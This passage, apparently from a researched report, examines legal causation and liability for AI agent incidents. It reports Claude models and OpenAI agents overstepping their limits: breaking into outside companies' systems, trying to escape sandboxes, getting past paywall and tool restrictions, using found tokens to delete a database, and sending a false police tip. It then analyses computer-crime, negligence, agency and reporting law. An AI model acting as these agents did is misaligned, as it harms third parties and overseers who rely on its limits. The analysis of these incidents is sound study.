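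Under the forensic definition, Anthropic has not shown that any of the four models knew it was violating its operator's intent. Its verdict of misalignment rests on a broader definition, which includes reading evidence selectively and continuing despite a risk. That definition seems reasonable for a company deciding what to train out of a model, since Mythos 5's partial self-deception did not make the security company whose database it entered any better off. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model's choice breaks the causal chain back to somebody else's fault. Under the legal rule, a later actor's recklessness can break that chain, but recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk. Mythos 5 comes closest to meeting that standard around action 70, when it acknowledged possible harm in most of its answers and still went ahead.

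### What the open connection explains

In September, as in July, Anthropic believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its September report called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the misaligned behaviour a second failure that the error had exposed. That ranking resembles the older convention about credentials. But the error was further from the harm in time, because the models' actions came between the two, and each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

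Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article for The Next Web, emphasised that one partner had built all four evaluations. On that reading, all four incidents resulted from a single fault in how the tests were supplied, and correcting it would have prevented them. No other correction in either report would have been as reliable, because a sealed network would have made the break-ins impossible unless a model broke out of it, while retraining would only have made them less likely.

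But the connection passes the but-for test just as the models' conduct does. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) occurred without a configuration error. The institute tests models in deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs there. In the other 34 it apparently did not, so a live connection was necessary for the harm but did not make it inevitable. The Record reported that the institute accepted that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

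Isolation is also mainly useful in tests, since many agents need the internet to do their work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running, but its own simulations give some reason for doubt. Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox in 59% of runs on software and data tasks unrelated to hacking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, did so in 70%. Those tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and Anthropic doesn't know how often its customers set such tasks.

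### METR's investigation

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The terms were broader than those OpenAI had given the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic promised to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let it talk to employees, who would be free to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have.

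METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. It published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more private data but concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. Neither review investigated the break-ins, so the explanation of why the Claude models acted as they did still comes from experiments that Anthropic designed and ran itself and graded largely with its own models.

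## Legal responsibility and the reports of autumn 2026

Anthropic's search through its transcripts, which began in July 2026, found milder cases as well as the break-ins. The company reported the milder cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web-fetching tool. In most cases the model met a restriction and found a way past it instead of stopping.

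### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the real-world impact was minimal. It considered the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

The review covered tests in which Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access, so a mistaken connection, the cause Anthropic named in July, can't explain misbehavior in them. But the evidence is thin because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents or transcripts, or a rate. Readers therefore can't tell how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction.

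Anthropic's main fix was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported that the tools had blocked every case the company described. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools would block cases nobody has found. The fix also doesn't change the model's tendency to behave this way.

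A case that fits the third group became public on 25 October. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had collected total vote counts that the state of Georgia charges for. Anthropic's staff were using the model to gather public data for a statistics project. "Without being asked to, the model requested a token" to query a dashboard, a spokesperson said. Claude did not access individual voter records or the registration system.

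Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) relays a Guardian report that an old version of the agency's website issued such tokens to visitors, so nobody had lost this one. Georgia's secretary of state's office then disputed the story. It said the information was available on its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026).

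Anthropic attributes the fault to a step the model took without being asked, and says it has since blocked such actions. If Georgia is right, the model had no barrier to bypass and the state had nothing to repair. But leaving the old website up was also a but-for cause, since taking it down would have prevented the episode. The model's belief about the fee would matter most for judging its conduct, but Anthropic has not published what the model believed.

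The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no credential. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it in July through an online form for information about unsolved murders. The form was open to the public by design, so neither Anthropic nor the police could blame an exposure. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). It described the fault as Claude submitting a form "when it should not have". The police instead criticised the company, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

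### Authorisation and intent in computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Among other things, it makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and obtain information. A prosecutor therefore has to show both that the access was unauthorized and that somebody intended it.

A working credential doesn't amount to authorization. In United States v. Nosal (2016), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld David Nosal's conviction. His associates had used a current employee's login to search his former company's database after the company had withdrawn their access. By that reasoning, a person who finds a stranger's token in a public archive has no permission to use it. The clinic case is different because the booking company was entitled to enter its own account, even though its agent did more than the engineer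 asked.

Intent is the greater difficulty. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) observe in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. The London firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit a human from doing what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, including using compromised credentials. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) contrasts the attack with earlier AI-assisted hacking, in which criminals instructed the AI and people stayed involved to some degree. In the Hugging Face attack, there was apparently no malicious human behind the agents, and reportedly no human directed their steps.

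Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round this. One provision of the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to tell a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disable its safeguards and leave it even a restricted route to the internet. They cite two cases in which a defendant's software had caused harm:

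- In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction.
- In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage to a car's system.

A weakness of the theory is that "recklessly" in that provision describes only the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to customers' cars. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have wanted its models to enter any outside company's systems. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that setting a model to attack a test target, knowing it might reach others, counts as intending the access that followed.

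OpenAI would probably find that argument harder to answer than Anthropic would, because OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, whereas Anthropic believed its test machines were offline. But the OpenAI leaders handling the July response did not know the full history, which would weaken a charge of recklessness.

### Whose access it is

The day after Ballard Spahr published its note, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity offered an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected. In June, Kerr (2026) had described the issue in *AI Agents and the CFAA* as whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime if its agent acts on Amazon with the customer's consent but against Amazon's wishes.

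In March a district court barred the agent. The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August, finding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed. The judges reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the decision may give developers some protection from such claims.

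The ruling would do little to help OpenAI or Anthropic in the cases from their own tests, where each company was both the developer and the user. It is also a poor guide to cases where an agent goes beyond its task. Perplexity's customers asked the agent to shop, whereas the engineer at PocketOS never asked for a token. If the user counts as the person accessing the computer, but neither intended nor knew about the access, the CFAA may not apply to anyone. The court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place, so its reasoning about agents could still change.

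Wu, a lawyer writing for the online digest of a Harvard law journal, has argued that agents should be presumed authorised under the CFAA. That presumption would suit an agent shopping through its user's own account much better than an agent using a leaked token, because the token's owner may never have dealt with the agent's operator.

British law may have a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause real harm online. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 directing the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer, including by "employing AI agents". The order changes which cases prosecutors pursue first but not the elements they have to prove, and its wording assumes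 that a person uses the agent to gain illegal access.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to show a violation, which raises the problem of intent again. They cannot use the Act to sue over negligent software design, so a victim who blames how a developer trained its model would probably have to rely on other law.

### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The victim does not have to show intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that experts consider the company that created the agent the most obvious target for a civil lawsuit.

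The strongest evidence against a developer may be its own publications. About two months before a Claude Opus 4.6 agent used the domain token at PocketOS, Anthropic's system card for the model had described it using another person's GitHub token. A claimant could cite the card to show that the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic could answer that it had published the risk and that the operator chose which files to open to the agent. The claimant would still need to identify what a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as different training or a firmer check before destructive commands.

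The operator's position depends heavily on who was harmed. If its agent uses a stranger's token, the stranger will ask why the operator let the agent search the internet and run commands unsupervised. An operator that harmed only itself would be the claimant, and most US states would reduce its compensation in proportion to its carelessness. In such a claim, PocketOS would face questions about the token in its files and the age of its backups.

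The owner of the exposed credential can also be a defendant. Hugging Face might argue that the users who leaked their tokens should have guarded them. That claim looks weak, because the users could hardly have expected hundreds of agents to combine those tokens with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. A company that leaves an administrator's token on a public page would have much less excuse.

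Any of these claims could fail for two reasons. US courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and it is uncertain whether deleted records count as damaged property. Software suppliers also commonly use contracts to limit what a customer can recover. The rental firms that lost their bookings had a contract with PocketOS but probably not with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway. They might recover from PocketOS, which could then pursue its suppliers.

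### Agency law

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in this sense, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

On that view, what the software did would still be PocketOS's act, despite Crane's reply that the agent had found the token for itself. A tribunal in British Columbia reasoned similarly in 2024 when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare. Treating the agent as an instrument establishes whose act it was, but a claimant suing for negligence still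 has to show that the operator was careless.

Courts could instead treat an AI agent like an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. An agent that uses a found token to finish its assigned task seems to be within that scope. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company whose name resembled its target's might also be within it. An agent pursuing its own aim would be a harder case, but investigators have found little sign of that in these incidents. Under this approach, the operator would pay without any inquiry into how the developer trained the model, unless it could recover the money from the developer afterwards.

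### What incident reports must explain about causes

The main reporting rules for advanced AI require the company that builds the model or system to report, but they differ in how much it has to explain.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Explanation of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A short, plain description of the incident; no analysis of causes |
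| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | A similar short description |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days; less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure | The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a final report within 60 days of resolution | A root cause analysis |

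California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers reported in November that New York had opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law would cover most incidents in which agents used exposed credentials. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. An agent that deletes a small company's database with a token it found meets none of these conditions.

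Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has told the authorities, which would help investigators who want to re-run the incident. But the article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and an ordinary coding agent is not normally among them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk obligations, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

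Of the four, only the code of practice explicitly requires a root cause analysis. The developer has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. MITRE's guidance, by contrast, leaves out whoever exploited a flaw. A developer that followed the code after an incident like PocketOS would start from the command its model wrote. It could list the token in the file as a contributing input, but could not give it as the full explanation.

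OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how far the code covers an unreleased model that a company is still testing, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were of that kind.

None of these rules requires the owner of the exposed credential to analyze the incident. The operator has at most a supporting role, since a business that uses a high-risk system in the EU must tell the provider about a serious incident. A developer rarely knows why a former employee's token still worked, so its root cause analysis will cover the model better than the exposure unless the other companies cooperate.

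### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

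The inquiry rests on the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices. Deception concerns what a company tells its customers, so an investigator would compare the safeguards it advertises with how its models behave. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A developer could argue that a customer who leaves a powerful token in a readable file could reasonably have avoided the harm.

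That argument has limits. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham for weak security after hackers had broken into its systems three times. The judges wrote that a company can generally be liable for foreseeable harm even if its conduct was not the "most proximate cause". Wyndham's position was like that of the owner of an exposed credential, but the same reasoning could also apply to a developer whose model used the credential.

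### Proposals to make developers pay

Congress is considering more direct rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that none of the three major proposals, including this draft, had become law, and that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If "third parties" means people outside the contract between developer and customer, the draft would more clearly help Hugging Face than PocketOS.

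The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July. One imposes strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took all reasonable care. The institute argues that the cost of catastrophic harm should fall on "the parties whose activity creates the risk". A victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so would not need the training records that only the developer holds. Weil (2024) had already called for strict liability for the creators of frontier models in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*.

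The other bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer of a product. A court would judge whether the model was defective by looking at how humans could control it, its safety and security protocols, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, with shares based on each one's "actual contribution to the harm", as the Future of Life Institute puts it. A court would still need a way to divide the harm among causes that were each necessary. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would also apply product liability to AI systems.

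Critics object that these rules would punish developers for what other people do. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, written against New York's RAISE bill, warns that developers would answer for "harms they did not cause and could not control", and compares this to holding Ford responsible whenever a criminal misuses one of its cars. The comparison fits cases where a user deliberately attacks someone with a model, but it fits poorly when the user wanted a routine repair and the agent looked for a token on its own. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer also controlled the test, the permissions and the safeguards.

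The objection is stronger where an operator has given an agent broad permissions and left tokens within its reach. The strict-liability bill exempts deployers and end users, so on its own it would give them no reason to remove exposed tokens from their files. But the bill covers only catastrophic harms and leaves existing negligence law in place, so a careless operator could still be liable.

Alliance for the Future also predicts that liability would stifle almost all AI development. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary of the AI LEAD Act says that the bill does not prevent innovation and that it gives companies a reason to design for safety first. Both sources advocate a position, and neither offers figures.

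Liability could also make companies less willing to document their own incidents, as Ezell and colleagues had warned, because anybody suing a developer could use its published reports. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to record each decision about safeguards before they make it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. That defence would help little under strict liability, which doesn't depend on how careful the developer was. A legislature that chose strict liability would therefore probably also have to require incident reports.
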